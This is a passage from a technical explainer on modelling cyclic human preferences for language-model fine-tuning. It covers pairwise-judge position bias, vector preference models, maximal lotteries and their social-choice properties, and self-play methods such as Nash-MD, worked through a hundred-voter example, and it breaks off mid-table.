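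A bias like this can create a cycle even when responses A, B and C are equally good. If the judge sees A before B, B before C, and C before A, it prefers the first response in each pair 62% of the time. The bias also undermines the theory of Nash training. Munos and colleagues assume antisymmetry when they define their game, so any policy should win exactly half the time against itself. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows that one of the guarantees for the trained policy requires a symmetric payoff.

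The repair is to run the judge in both orders and combine the answers. There are two common-sense ways to do it:

- **Average the probabilities.** Take half of P(y beats z) + 1 − P(z beats y). For A and B this gives 54.7%.
- **Average the log-odds.** With A first they are 0.7 in favor of A, and with B first they are 0.3 in favor of B. Half the difference is 0.2, which is 55%.

Averaging the probabilities and averaging the log-odds both restore antisymmetry exactly, but they differ in how well they recover the underlying preference, and the difference grows with the bias. If the bonus for coming first were 3 instead of 0.5, the judge would give A 96% when A came first and B 94% when B came first. Averaging the probabilities would then give A only 51%, while averaging the log-odds would still give 55%. Real position bias varies from pair to pair, so neither method will work as neatly as in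 this example. Neither method corrects for a judge that prefers long or flattering responses in both orders.

Running a pairwise judge in both orders doubles the compute it needs, which is already high. A reward model processes each response once, so ten responses take ten runs. A pairwise judge has 45 pairs to compare, or 90 runs in both orders, and each run processes two responses. For a hundred responses, the reward model takes 100 runs and the judge takes 9,900. The version of NLHF that Munos and colleagues implement needs little compute per step because it compares just one response from each of two policies, but the compute becomes a serious problem for methods that draw many responses to each prompt and compare them all.

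### Responses as vectors

The General Preference Model (GPM) of Zhang and colleagues gets antisymmetry and a low cost from the same design. A language model reads each response once, along with the prompt, and outputs a short list of numbers, which is a vector. A fixed formula then compares any two vectors. With two numbers per response, the formula is:

s(y, z) = y₁z₂ − y₂z₁, and P(y beats z) = σ(s(y, z))

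Swapping y and z only changes the sign of s, a property called skew-symmetry, so the two probabilities always add up to one. For longer vectors, the model applies the formula to each successive pair of numbers and adds the results.

Two numbers are enough for the hundred people. Let A = (1, 0), B = (−1, 0.2) and C = (−1, −0.4). Then:

- s(A, B) = 1 × 0.2 − 0 × (−1) = 0.2, so A beats B 55% of the time.
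- s(B, C) = (−1) × (−0.4) − 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6, so B beats C 65% of the time.
- s(C, A) = (−1) × 0 − (−0.4) × 1 = 0.4, so C beats A 60% of the time.

If we draw the vectors as arrows from the origin, a response beats every response whose arrow lies less than half a turn counterclockwise from its own. The arrows for A, B and C go all the way around the origin, so each response beats the next in a cycle. A Bradley–Terry model is the special case in which every response has the same second number. Its arrows all end on a straight line that misses the origin, so they can't go all the way around it and the preferences can't form a cycle.

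Zhang and colleagues prove that vectors of this kind can reproduce any table of preference probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, however cyclic, if each vector has twice as many numbers as there are responses. The proof doesn't guarantee this for the models they train, which use two to eight numbers per response and must handle any response. They also fix every vector's length at one and let the prompt determine the overall scale, which keeps the scores bounded but makes the model somewhat less flexible. For example, two numbers per response are then not quite enough to match the hundred people exactly.

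### Separating the ranking from the cycle

Most real sets of responses probably contain some order as well as some cycles, as in the earlier case where everyone ranks a new response D above A, B and C. A GPM with two numbers per response can't represent that case. The arrows for A, B and C surround the origin, so no fourth arrow can have all three within half a turn counterclockwise of it.

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* deals with this by adding an ordinary score to the vector formula:

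log-odds of y over z = (r(y) − r(z)) + s(y, z)

The result is the Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model (HRC). If r(D) is high enough, D beats every other response, whatever the vectors are. The model is justified by a theorem about games. Once we fix how much weight each response gets, any antisymmetric table of log-odds splits in exactly one way into a ranking part and a cyclic part. For any two responses, the ranking part is the difference between their average log-odds against the whole pool, and the cyclic part is what remains.

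For the hundred people, with equal weights, the averages are −0.07 for A, 0.13 for B and −0.07 for C. The split is:

| Pair | Log-odds | Ranking part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| B over C | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| C over A | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |

The Bradley–Terry fit recovers the ranking part, which puts B ahead of the other two by 0.2, and discards the cyclic part, which here is twice as large. The split still depends on the pool, because the ranking part is an average over it. Having three wordings of A in the pool would change both columns but not their sum, which is what training uses.

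The vector part of a trained HRC doesn't reliably measure how cyclic people's preferences are, because it is purely cyclic only if the vectors average to zero across responses. In one trained model, the vectors had length one and averaged about (0.13, −0.51), which is far from zero, so they also captured some of the ranking.

The researchers also argue that longer vectors alone would not solve the problem of D. They show that four numbers per response can represent a cycle and a response that beats every member of it, but claim that for any fixed vector length, some cycle leaves no room for such a response. However, their proof fixes the cycle's vectors in advance, and their own four-number construction can represent the same cycle with different vectors that do leave room. The main reason to add a separate score is therefore that it makes a common pattern easy to learn.

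### Accuracy on cyclic and ordinary data

Zhang and colleagues had to build preference cycles to test GPM on them. They started from UltraFeedback, where each response has separate ratings for instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. They looked for three responses that form a loop when the criterion changes from pair to pair. For example, A might beat B on honesty, B beat C on helpfulness, and C beat A on honesty. This gave four datasets of 216 to 363 instances each.

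GPM predicted 100% of the test comparisons in all four datasets. Bradley–Terry models predicted between 50.0% and 62.9%, which Zhang and colleagues liken to random guessing. But no ranking can get more than two of the three comparisons in a cycle right, so the highest accuracy possible with a single score is 67%. The Bradley–Terry model came within about five percentage points of that maximum on three of the four datasets.

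The perfect score shows that GPM can store a cycle, but little more. The models trained on a few hundred instances for 50 epochs, and the test comparisons were different pairs from the same data. The cyclic preferences also come from a rule that switches criteria, not from a judge. A judge who weighed all four criteria together might have ranked the same responses without a cycle.

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* extended the test with a fourth response that beats the other three on every criterion used. Three of the six comparisons then involve the best response, and the other three form the cycle. Accuracy rose from 50% to about 75% as the models learned to identify the best response, and then towards 100% as they learned the cycle. HRC finished the first stage sooner than a GPM with four numbers per response and ended with higher accuracy. A GPM with two numbers per response failed to learn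 the cycle, as expected from the geometry.

For ordinary data, both teams trained their models on about 80,000 comparisons from a public collection and tested them on RewardBench, where the task is to prefer the better of two responses. The second team also used RewardBench 2, a harder test where the task is usually to pick the best of four. The table gives each model's average accuracy at its best vector length.

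| Test and base model | Bradley–Terry | GPM | HRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, Gemma 2B (Zhang and colleagues) | 74.9% | 82.3% | – |
| RewardBench, Gemma 2B (*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*) | 79.8% | 81.0% | 82.2% |
| RewardBench, Llama 3.1 8B (Zhang and colleagues) | 90.6% | 91.9% | – |
| RewardBench, Llama 3.1 8B (*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*) | 90.5% | 91.1% | 92.0% |
| RewardBench 2, Gemma 2B (*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*) | 55.9% | 56.4% | 57.6% |
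| RewardBench 2, Llama 3.1 8B (*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*) | 70.1% | 70.1% | 71.0% |

The one large gain in the table, 7.4 points for GPM on Gemma 2B, shrank to 1.2 points when the second team retrained the models. Most of the change came from the Bradley–Terry baseline, which scored five points higher the second time. The remaining differences are around a point, and small design choices move the results by similar amounts. For example, removing the rule that vectors have length one raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 0.6 points in one version of HRC on Llama and lowered it by one point in another.

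The second team highlights HRC's lead on the part of RewardBench 2 where questions have several equally valid answers. On Llama, HRC scored 74.5% there, and both rivals scored 73.5%. These percentages fit a set of 102 questions, so the lead is one question.

Neither benchmark can show much about cyclic preferences, because two responses to a prompt can't form a cycle and a test with a known best answer never requires a model to represent one. The small gains for GPM and HRC on these tests are therefore unlikely to come from their ability to model cycles. A developer with mostly transitive data would lose little accuracy by keeping a single score. If the data are cyclic, the choice between a pairwise judge and a vector model depends mostly on how many comparisons the training method needs.

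## Choosing the target: the maximal lottery

A preference model can represent the hundred people's cycle exactly, but the developer still has to choose a target for the policy. Nash training aims for a maximal lottery, a distribution over responses that no other distribution beats more than half the time.

### The game and its solution

Suppose two players each choose a response to the same prompt without seeing the other's choice, and people then vote between the two responses. A player's payoff is the margin of the vote:

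M(y, z) = P(y beats z) − P(z beats y)

For the hundred people, the margins of the row response against the column response are:

| | Against A | Against B | Against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | +0.10 | −0.20 |
| B | −0.10 | 0 | +0.30 |
| C | +0.20 | −0.30 | 0 |

The game is zero-sum, because one player's gain is the other's loss, and symmetric, because both players have the same options and payoffs. A player who always chooses A can lose by 0.20, one who always chooses B by 0.10, and one who always chooses C by 0.30. B is the safest single choice, but an opponent who expects it will choose A and win 55% to 45%.

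A player can do better by choosing at random. If one player draws from lottery p and the other from lottery q, the average margin is

M(p, q) = sum over y and z of p(y) · q(z) · M(y, z)

The maximal lotteries are the maximin strategies of this game, meaning the lotteries p that maximize the minimum of M(p, q) over all q.

The minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, implies that a lottery that never loses on average exists however cyclic the preferences are. The theorem applies to zero-sum games with finitely many options, and there are only finitely many responses up to a given length. Let v be the highest average margin that a player can guarantee by randomizing. By the theorem, the opponent has a lottery that holds the player to v, so the most the opponent can guarantee is −v. The game is symmetric, so both players can guarantee the same amount. Therefore v = −v, so v is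 zero, and a lottery that guarantees v has an average margin of at least zero against every rival.

To find the maximal lottery for the hundred people, let a, b and c be the probabilities of A, B and C. All three must be positive. A lottery without C would lose to A if it gave B any probability, and A alone would lose to C. The same argument shows that a and b must be positive.

The lottery must also tie with each response. Its margin against itself is zero, and this is the weighted average of its margins against A, B and C. None of those margins is negative, so they must all be zero:

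- Against A: −0.10b + 0.20c = 0, so b = 2c.
- Against B: 0.10a − 0.30c = 0, so a = 3c.
- The probabilities add up to one, so 3c + 2c + c = 1 and c = 1/6.

The maximal lottery gives A a probability of 1/2, B 1/3 and C 1/6. Its win rates confirm the ties:

| Opponent | Win rate of the lottery |
|---|---|
| A | 1/2 × 50% + 1/3 × 45% + 1/6 × 60% = 50% |
| B | 1/2 × 55% + 1/3 × 50% + 1/6 × 35% = 50% |
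| C | 1/2 × 40% + 1/3 × 65% + 1/6 × 50% = 50% |

In a cycle of three, each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. A gets the most because B beats C by the largest margin, and B would beat the lottery if A, which beats B, had less probability. Only 20 of the hundred people rank A first, so the probabilities are not shares of support.

The hundred people's preferences have exactly one maximal lottery, but ties can produce several. If people split 50–50 between two responses, every way of dividing the probability between them is a maximal lottery. Brandl and Brandt (2026) point out in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* that an odd number of voters always has exactly one maximal lottery, so adding any one person to an even electorate leaves only one.

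### From voting theory to fine-tuning

The French mathematician Germain Kreweras published the idea in 1965. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015) notes that Kreweras used only the winner of each contest, not the margin. That version would give A, B and C one third each. Peter Fishburn independently proposed maximal lotteries in 1984 and studied them in more detail. His definition covers a family of lotteries because it allows the margins to be transformed in various ways before the game is solved. Economists, mathematicians, political scientists and computer scientists have since rediscovered the idea, often under new names.

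One of those names is the von Neumann winner, which Dudík and colleagues used in 2015 in work on dueling bandits. In these problems, a program repeatedly picks two options, learns which one won, and uses the results to look for good options.

Munos and colleagues first applied the idea to fine-tuning language models in 2023, when they proposed NLHF. In *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) used the same target but called it the minimax winner. They showed that a minimax winner exists for policies using Sion's minimax theorem, a later generalization of von Neumann's.

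Swamy and colleagues illustrate the target with four options, a, b, c and d. Option a beats c, c beats d, and d beats a, while b loses to a and d but not to c. The Copeland rule, which counts wins, would rank a and d above c. The minimax winner gives a, c and d one third each, because a win over b doesn't help any of them against the others.

Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) center *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* on the link to voting theory. They argue that developers should choose a voting rule for its properties and then train the model to imitate it. They prove that NLHF approximates maximal lotteries. For a single prompt, the two coincide without the KL penalty.

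### What speaks for it

If there is a Condorcet winner, the maximal lottery gives it 100% probability. Maura-Rivero and colleagues show how this differs from reward-based training with an example in which two people rank three colors red, green, blue, and three people rank them blue, red, green. A majority prefers blue, but red has the higher Borda score because everyone ranks it first or second. A reward model would favor red, but the maximal lottery gives blue every time.

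They call the reward model's choice counterintuitive, although no one ranks red last. The choice also depends on green, because the reward model would rank blue first if green were removed. Removing green does not change the maximal lottery, which already gave it zero probability.

This protection covers only responses that the lottery never gives. A response that it does give can change how it divides probability between two others. Among the hundred people, A beats B, so A would get all the probability if C were not an option. With C available, B gets a third.

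When there is no Condorcet winner, the maximal lottery stays inside the Smith set, the smallest non-empty set of responses whose members each beat every response outside it. If a lottery gave some probability to responses outside the set, a rival lottery could copy it but leave those responses out. On average, the rival would tie when the original drew a response from inside the set and win when it drew one from outside, so the original would not be maximal. A lottery entirely outside the set would lose to any member of it. The target therefore never includes a response that loses to every member of the Smith set, however many such responses the model can produce.

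Exact duplicates don't change the total probability of each answer either. If the pool contains three wordings of A and people are evenly split between them, a reward model would rank C first, as the previous section showed. The maximal lottery still gives the three wordings 1/2 in total, B 1/3 and C 1/6. If 60 people preferred one wording of A to both others, that wording would get the whole 1/2.

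Brandl and colleagues turned two properties of this kind into a characterization:

- **Population-consistency.** If two groups of people would each choose the same lottery, the combined group should be able to choose it too.
- **Composition-consistency.** Adding variants of a response should not affect the probabilities of other responses, and the variants should divide their share as they would if they were the only options.

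Population-consistency matters to a developer who merges preference datasets, as Swamy and colleagues point out. Composition-consistency matters because language models paraphrase so much.

No rule that picks winners without using probabilities satisfies both population-consistency and composition-consistency. Among rules that use probabilities, only the maximal lottery satisfies both, given some technical requirements such as continuity. Borda's rule satisfies population-consistency, but adding variants of a response can change its result. Drawing a person at random and using their favorite response also satisfies population-consistency, and it gives A 20%, B 45% and C 35%. But it fails composition-consistency because it divides probability between variants in proportion to their support. It can also choose another response when there is a Condorcet winner.

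The theorem also supports using the plain margins rather than another member of Fishburn's family. Cubing each margin would give A 75%, B 22% and C 3%. That version handles variants correctly, but two groups that choose the same lottery separately might not choose it once they merge.

The original proof described an electorate only by the fraction of people who hold each ranking. Brandl and Brandt extended it to ordinary electorates with a finite number of voters. They showed that the theorem needs an unlimited supply of possible responses. With a finite supply, a few other rules satisfy both axioms, though they still choose lotteries close to maximal.

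### How much average welfare it can lose

These axioms don't measure how satisfied people are with the responses they get. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure this with a quantity from voting theory called distortion. In their model, each person assigns every response a utility u between 0 and 1 and compares responses with some noise:

P(this person prefers y to z) = σ(β · (u(y) − u(z)))

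This is the Bradley–Terry model again, but with different utilities for each person. Here β measures how reliably people choose the response with higher utility, and is unrelated to the KL penalty. If β = 5, a person whose utilities for two responses differ by 0.2 picks the better one 73% of the time. If they differ by 1, the figure is 99%.

The distortion of a training method is the worst case, over all populations, of this ratio:

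(highest average utility that any policy could reach) / (average utility of the trained policy)

A policy with a distortion of 1 always achieves the maximum available welfare, while one with a distortion of 3 could achieve as little as a third of it.

Some loss is unavoidable because comparisons reveal too little about utilities. Suppose there are two responses, A and B, and β = 5. 90% of people slightly prefer A (utility 0.05 for A, 0 for B), and the other 10% strongly prefer B (0 for A, 1 for B). A wins 50.7% of comparisons, so the maximal lottery always gives A, even though B's average utility is 0.10, more than twice A's 0.045.

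No other method could reliably do better with the same data. A would also win 50.7% of comparisons if 10% of people strongly preferred A and 90% preferred B by about 0.04, and in that population A is much the better response. Gölz and colleagues prove that if each person contributes one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

(β / 2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

At β = 5, this bound is about 2.5. The paper's main result is that the maximal lottery matches the bound, so it has the lowest possible distortion. The table compares the methods for large β, assuming unlimited comparisons.

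| Method | Without a KL limit | With a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, at best | about β/2 | about β/2 |
| NLHF | about β/2 | about β/2 |
| RLHF | between about β and a multiple of β² | at least exponential in β |

With a KL limit, each method is compared with the best policy that stays equally close to the reference policy. The NLHF guarantee holds for any reference policy, any limit and any way of choosing which pairs people compare. RLHF's distortion, however, can be arbitrarily large even for a fixed β if the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently. The RLHF results also apply to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model.

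These results concern the worst-case population, so they don't show that ordinary reward-trained models are exponentially bad. They also guarantee little when people choose sharply. The hundred people always give the same answer to the same comparison, which corresponds to an infinite β, so the theorem gives no guarantee for them. The theorem is best read as a reason to prefer NLHF to RLHF when people disagree and their choices are noisy, especially if the developer can't control which pairs people see.

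### Strength of preference, near-copies and small shifts

The maximal lottery doesn't account for how strongly people feel, because its margins count only how many people prefer each response. That is why it selected A in the example of the 90% and the 10%. This is mainly a limitation of the data. Halpern and colleagues survey ways to collect more information, such as asking each person for two comparisons instead of one, or recording how long they take to decide. Two comparisons per person can be enough to identify the different types of people in a population, but only under assumptions about the structure of their preferences. A developer who knew the types could aim directly for high average utility, or for a fairer distribution of it.

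The lottery ignores exact duplicates, but Halpern and colleagues warn that adding a response arbitrarily close to an existing one can still change it. Suppose 51 people prefer A to B and 49 prefer B to A, so A gets 100%. Someone then adds a copy of B with one word changed, and two of the 51 prefer this new version to A. If most people also prefer it to B, it beats both and gets 100%, so an edit that changed how only two people compare the response with A has changed what everyone receives. In a larger population, an even smaller edit could tip a closer contest.

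Small changes in the population can have the same effect. The table shows what happens to the maximal lottery if some of the 20 people who rank ABC change to BAC. This change affects only the contest between A and B.

| People who switch | A beats B | Probability of A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 50% | 33% | 17% |
| 4 | 51% | 58% | 38% | 4% |
| 6 | 49% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

When the number of people who turn against A rises from four to six, A's probability falls from 58% to zero. Before that drop, it increases as more people turn against A. This happens because A's win over B gets narrower, which reduces C's probability, and A and B divide the probability that C loses.

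When two groups of equal size prefer different options, a small error in the preference model can completely change the minimax winner. In an exact tie, every split between the options is a minimax winner, but if the model wrongly puts one option at 50.1%, the minimax winner gives that option all the probability. This weakens one of the arguments for the target, because Swamy and colleagues object to reward models on the grounds that a small error in the same situation can make the policy choose one option almost exclusively. A KL penalty softens the jump in both methods.

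### Robust versions

Two papers from 2026 try to make the target less sensitive by preparing for several possible sets of preferences at once.

*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses lotteries to compare whole models rather than responses, but the mathematics is the same. It replaces the single table of margins with a set of plausible tables, called an ambiguity set. A robust lottery does as well as possible against the toughest opponent under the least favorable table in the set.

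Their example has three models and two groups of users. In the English-speaking group, Model 1 beats Models 2 and 3, and Model 2 beats Model 3, each with 80% of the vote. The Spanish-speaking group agrees except that Model 3 beats Model 1, also with 80%, which creates a cycle. If English speakers are slightly more than half of the pooled data, the maximal lottery always picks Model 1, even though Spanish speakers prefer Model 3 to it 80% of the time. Solving the robust problem for these numbers gives a lottery that picks Model 1 with probability two thirds and Model 2 with probability one third. This lottery wins at least 40% of the time in both groups against any opponent, while Model 1 alone guarantees only 20%.

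Votes from LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, showed a similar pattern when divided into four groups by prompt language. The maximal lottery for the pooled votes put all its probability on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The robust lottery spread its probability over four models and had a substantially higher win rate in its worst group.

Robust lotteries keep versions of the earlier guarantees. A model that never loses in any table and sometimes beats each rival still gets 100% of the probability. Adding variants of a model that do no better than the original against any opponent leaves the probabilities of all other models unchanged. This covers inferior near-copies but not the one-word improvement to B, which could still change the result of a close contest.

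*Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to fine-tuning. It addresses "fragile consensus", where a policy depends on majorities too narrow to distinguish from noise. Its policy maximizes its win rate, minus the usual KL penalty, against the worst combination of rival policy and preference probabilities. These probabilities may differ from the estimates by up to a fixed total KL divergence, shared among all pairs.

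A simplified version of the hundred-person example shows the possible gain. Suppose the developer knows only that A beats B between 45% and 55% of the time. The original lottery could then win as little as 45% of the time against B, and always giving B could win as little against A. An even split between A and B wins at least 47.5% of the time against either.

The full problem is hard to compute, so Ahmed and colleagues optimize an approximation that never overstates the guarantee. In small artificial games, their policy had a better worst case than ordinary Nash training on every prompt. For text summaries, outside AI judges preferred its output in five of six configurations. Ahmed and colleagues present these experiments as illustrations of the method, not as a check on the guarantee.

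Preparing a policy for more possibilities can lower the win rate it guarantees but never raise it. Someone must also decide which groups or errors to prepare for. This seems reasonable to ask when a developer can name the groups, such as speakers of different languages. Choosing a general allowance for error is harder, and Ahmed and colleagues leave its size to experts or users.

### Leaving the answer to chance

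The remaining objection is that two people who ask the same question may get different answers by luck. Brandl and colleagues accept that a lottery would be highly controversial in a presidential election, but think it is more suitable for small, recurring decisions, such as where coworkers have lunch or which song an internet radio station plays next. A chatbot's answers to everyday questions are more like the station's song choices, and language models already draw their responses at random. For medical advice, though, a developer may reasonably want everyone to get the same answer.

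How much the lottery randomizes depends on the preferences. If there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery chooses it with probability 1, and Brandl and colleagues cite evidence that most political elections have one. But in one simulation they cite, with 15 voters, the chance of a Condorcet winner fell from 98% with three options to 59% with 50, and a language model has far more than 50 possible responses. Still, in simulations with up to 30 options, the lottery gave positive probability to fewer than four on average.

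*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2026) avoids the randomness by letting the players move in turn. A Leader policy gives a response, and a Follower policy sees it and tries to give one that people prefer. Without a KL penalty, the Leader has no reason to randomize, because the Follower sees the actual response before replying. For the hundred people, the Leader chooses B, which wins 45% of the time against its strongest rival, compared with 40% for A and 35% for C. The Follower answers B with A, A with C, and C with B. Pásztor and colleagues prefer this target because its answers are consistent and it helps a user who rejects the first one. That user sees B, A and C in three attempts, whereas independent draws from the maximal lottery would take 7.3 on average to produce all three. A user who sees only the Leader's response always gets B, even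 though 55 of the hundred people prefer A to B.

Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, object to the worst-case opponent, which they consider too pessimistic, rather than to the randomness. They find it more natural to keep replacing the current response with one that people tend to prefer. In their method, the probability of moving from response x to response y is proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(U(x, y)), where U measures how strongly people prefer y to x. The target policy gives each response the share of time that this process spends on it in the long run. If U is the log-odds of the preference and the reference policy gives each response one third, the hundred people's target is 32% A, 38% B and 30% C. The reward-trained policy with τ = 1 gives B 38% and the others 31% each, so the cyclic part of the preferences changes the result by only about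 one percentage point. Koriyama and Liang prove that their target and the KL-regularized Nash policy both stay close to a reward-based policy when the cyclic part is small.

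## Computing the target by self-play

A few lines of algebra give the maximal lottery for three responses. That method needs the preference probability for every pair of responses, and a language model has far too many possible responses to tabulate them all. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 possible responses of 100 tokens. Nash training therefore approaches the target gradually, by repeatedly sampling responses from the current policy, having a judge compare them, and adjusting the policy.

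### Why one model is enough

The maximal lottery is the solution to a two-player game, and Swamy and colleagues prove that a single model can find it by playing against itself. This avoids training two models against each other, which requires fitting both in memory and is often unstable.

Their argument uses a no-regret learner. A learner here is any procedure that picks a policy each round, then adjusts based on how well every alternative would have done. Its regret after T rounds is the total payoff of the best fixed policy in hindsight minus the total payoff the learner earned. The learner is no-regret if its regret divided by T goes to zero whatever the opponent does.

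Suppose two copies of such a learner start from the same policy and play each other. The game is symmetric, so both face the same payoffs in the first round and make the same adjustment. They therefore remain identical in every later round, which makes the second copy redundant.

The guarantee for the single learner takes only a few lines to prove. Let π₁, …, π_T be its policies and M the vote margin from the previous section. The opponent in round t is π_t itself, and a policy's margin against itself is zero, so the learner earns nothing in total. Its regret is therefore the total margin of the best fixed rival:

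M(π′, π₁) + … + M(π′, π_T) ≤ Reg(T), for every rival π′

Dividing by T turns the left side into the margin of π′ against the average policy, which picks one of the T rounds at random and answers with that round's policy. No policy beats the average policy by more than Reg(T)/T. As T grows, the average policy approaches a maximal lottery.

Researchers usually measure the remaining error by the duality gap, the sum of what each player could gain by switching to a best response. It is zero only at an equilibrium. Both players here use the same policy, so the gap is at most 2·Reg(T)/T.

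In practice, Swamy and colleagues sample several responses from the policy, have the judge compare every pair, and use each response's share of wins as its reward. They then train the policy on these rewards with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. Unlike a fixed reward model's score, this reward changes whenever the policy changes.

### The policy circles while its average settles

The best-known no-regret learner is multiplicative weights:

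π_{t+1}(y) is proportional to π_t(y) · exp(η · P(y beats π_t))

Here P(y beats π_t) is the chance that response y beats a response drawn from the current policy π_t, and η is the step size. The update raises the probability of responses that win more than half the time and lowers the probability of the rest.

This example uses the hundred people, η = 5, and a policy that starts with a probability of one third on each response. Against this policy, B wins 53.3% of the time, and A and C each win 48.3%. The first update therefore raises B's probability to 39% and lowers A's and C's to 30% each. As B becomes more common, A does better, because A beats B. C then does better once A is common, and B does better again once C is common. The table shows the policy every seven rounds, along with the average policy over all rounds so far.

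| Round | A now | B now | C now | A average | B average | C average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 8 | 35% | 58% | 7% | 31% | 50% | 20% |
| 15 | 67% | 30% | 3% | 41% | 47% | 12% |
| 22 | 75% | 11% | 14% | 52% | 37% | 11% |
| 29 | 27% | 20% | 53% | 51% | 31% | 17% |

By round 29 the policy has almost completed a full cycle, and its average is close to the maximal lottery of 50%, 33% and 17%. A rival that always answers B would beat the round-29 policy 56.7% of the time. The best rival against the average policy always answers C and wins only about 50.5% of the time.

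More rounds would not bring the current policy any closer to the maximal lottery. The KL divergence from the lottery to the current policy rises from 0.087 at the start to 0.29 by round 29. In this game the lottery ties with every response, and therefore with every policy, so moving towards it gives no advantage. Meanwhile, each step overshoots slightly and pushes the policy away from the lottery. Smaller steps slow this drift but don't reverse it.

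The average also needs small steps to keep improving. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, prove that with a step size η proportional to 1/√T, the duality gap of the average shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. The standard bound for n responses is that no rival's win rate against the average exceeds one half by more than √((ln n)/(2T)). Reducing this margin to one percentage point takes about 5,500 rounds for three responses and 5.8 million for 10^500 responses, only about a thousand times as many. This assumes that each round uses the exact win rate of every response, which is impossible for a language model, and much of what follows is about approximating it.

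### What an average costs

One can sample from the average policy by picking a past round at random and letting that round's model answer, but this requires keeping the model from every round. An 8-billion-parameter model takes about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so a thousand rounds would take about 16 terabytes, and a service would need every copy ready for use.

Swamy and colleagues point out that an average of policies is itself a policy, so in principle one model could represent it, but that model's weights are hard to find. Averaging the weights of two networks does not generally average their probabilities, and training a new network to imitate the mixture would need samples from all the old ones. Munos and colleagues try a substitute that needs less computation, Nash-EMA, in which the opponent's weights are a moving average of the model's past weights. They describe it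 as a first-order approximation to a mixture of past policies.

Developers deploy the last model or the best recent checkpoint, so they need last-iterate convergence, meaning that the current policy itself approaches the target.

### The regularised game and Nash-MD

Munos and colleagues get this property by adding the KL penalty to the game. Both players now pay for moving away from the reference policy:

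P_τ(π beats π′) = P(π beats π′) − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + τ · KL(π′ ‖ π_ref)

One player's penalty is the other's gain, so the payoffs still add up to one. This game has exactly one equilibrium, the regularised Nash policy, written π*_τ. It satisfies

π*_τ(y) is proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(P(y beats π*_τ) / τ)

This is the formula for the best RLHF policy, with the win rate against π*_τ in place of the reward. Because π*_τ appears on both sides, one can't compute it in a single step.

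The penalty supplies the inward pull that the original game lacks. From the formula above one can derive that

P_τ(π*_τ beats π) = 1/2 + τ · KL(π ‖ π*_τ)

so the equilibrium beats every other policy in the regularised game, by more the further away that policy is.

Nash-MD, the algorithm of Munos and colleagues, repeats two operations (MD is for mirror descent, the family of methods that includes multiplicative weights).

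1. Mix the current policy with the reference policy:

   π_mix(y) is proportional to π_t(y)^(1−ητ) · π_ref(y)^(ητ)

2. Take a multiplicative-weights step from the mixture, with the mixture as the opponent:

   π_{t+1}(y) is proportional to π_mix(y) · exp(η · P(y beats π_mix))

The geometric mixture averages the logarithms of the probabilities under π_t and π_ref, then exponentiates the results and rescales them to add up to one. If ητ = 0.5, each response's probability is proportional to √(π_t(y) · π_ref(y)).

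The main theorem bounds the distance to the regularised Nash policy after one update:

KL(π*_τ ‖ π_{t+1}) ≤ (1 − ητ) · KL(π*_τ ‖ π_t) + 2η²

The factor 1 − ητ comes from the penalty and shrinks the distance. The term 2η² allows for overshooting. Without a penalty the factor would be 1, and only the overshoot would be left, which is how the policy in the table drifted outwards. With one, the shrinking wins as long as the steps get smaller at the right speed. Munos and colleagues use η_t = 2/(τ(t+2)), which gives

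KL(π*_τ ‖ π_T) ≤ 8 / (τ²(T+1))

The proof is by induction. If the bound holds after t updates, the one-step inequality implies that the next distance is at most (8/τ²)[t/((t+1)(t+2)) + 1/(t+2)²]. The sum in brackets is less than 1/(t+2), so the bound also holds after t+1 updates.

The bound applies to the last policy, so there is no need to store earlier ones, and it does not depend on the number of responses. But it is very loose. For the hundred people with a uniform reference and τ = 0.1, it equals 800/(T+1), while the starting distance is only 0.022. The bound therefore does not guarantee any progress until about 36,000 updates.

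Nash-MD itself is much faster than that on this example. With τ = 0.1 and the same step size as in the table, η = 5, it reaches 30% A, 44% B and 26% C after five updates and then hardly moves. The exact target is 33%, 42% and 25%. The small error remains because the step size is fixed, and a decreasing step size would remove it.

Ordinary mirror descent on the regularised game differs from Nash-MD only in using the current policy as the opponent instead of the mixture. Munos and colleagues cite a proof that the last policy of ordinary mirror descent also converges, but the speed depends on the smallest probability in the reference policy, which is close to zero for a language model. Later work, described below, gives bounds without this dependence.

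The mixture is awkward for a language model, since rescaling it would take a sum over every possible response. Munos and colleagues approximate it by mixing the probabilities one token at a time. Their practical version, Nash-MD-PG, draws y from the current policy and z from this mixture, asks the preference model once which is better, and moves the weights in the direction

∇log π(y) · (P(y beats z) − 1/2 − τ · log(π(y) / π_ref(y)))

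Subtracting 1/2 leaves the average direction unchanged but makes individual updates less noisy.

### How far the penalty moves the target

The regularised Nash policy differs from the maximal lottery. The table shows the solution π*_τ for the hundred people with a uniform reference policy. The last column gives the win rate of the strongest rival when no penalty applies.

| τ | A | B | C | Strongest rival wins |
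|---|---|---|---|---|
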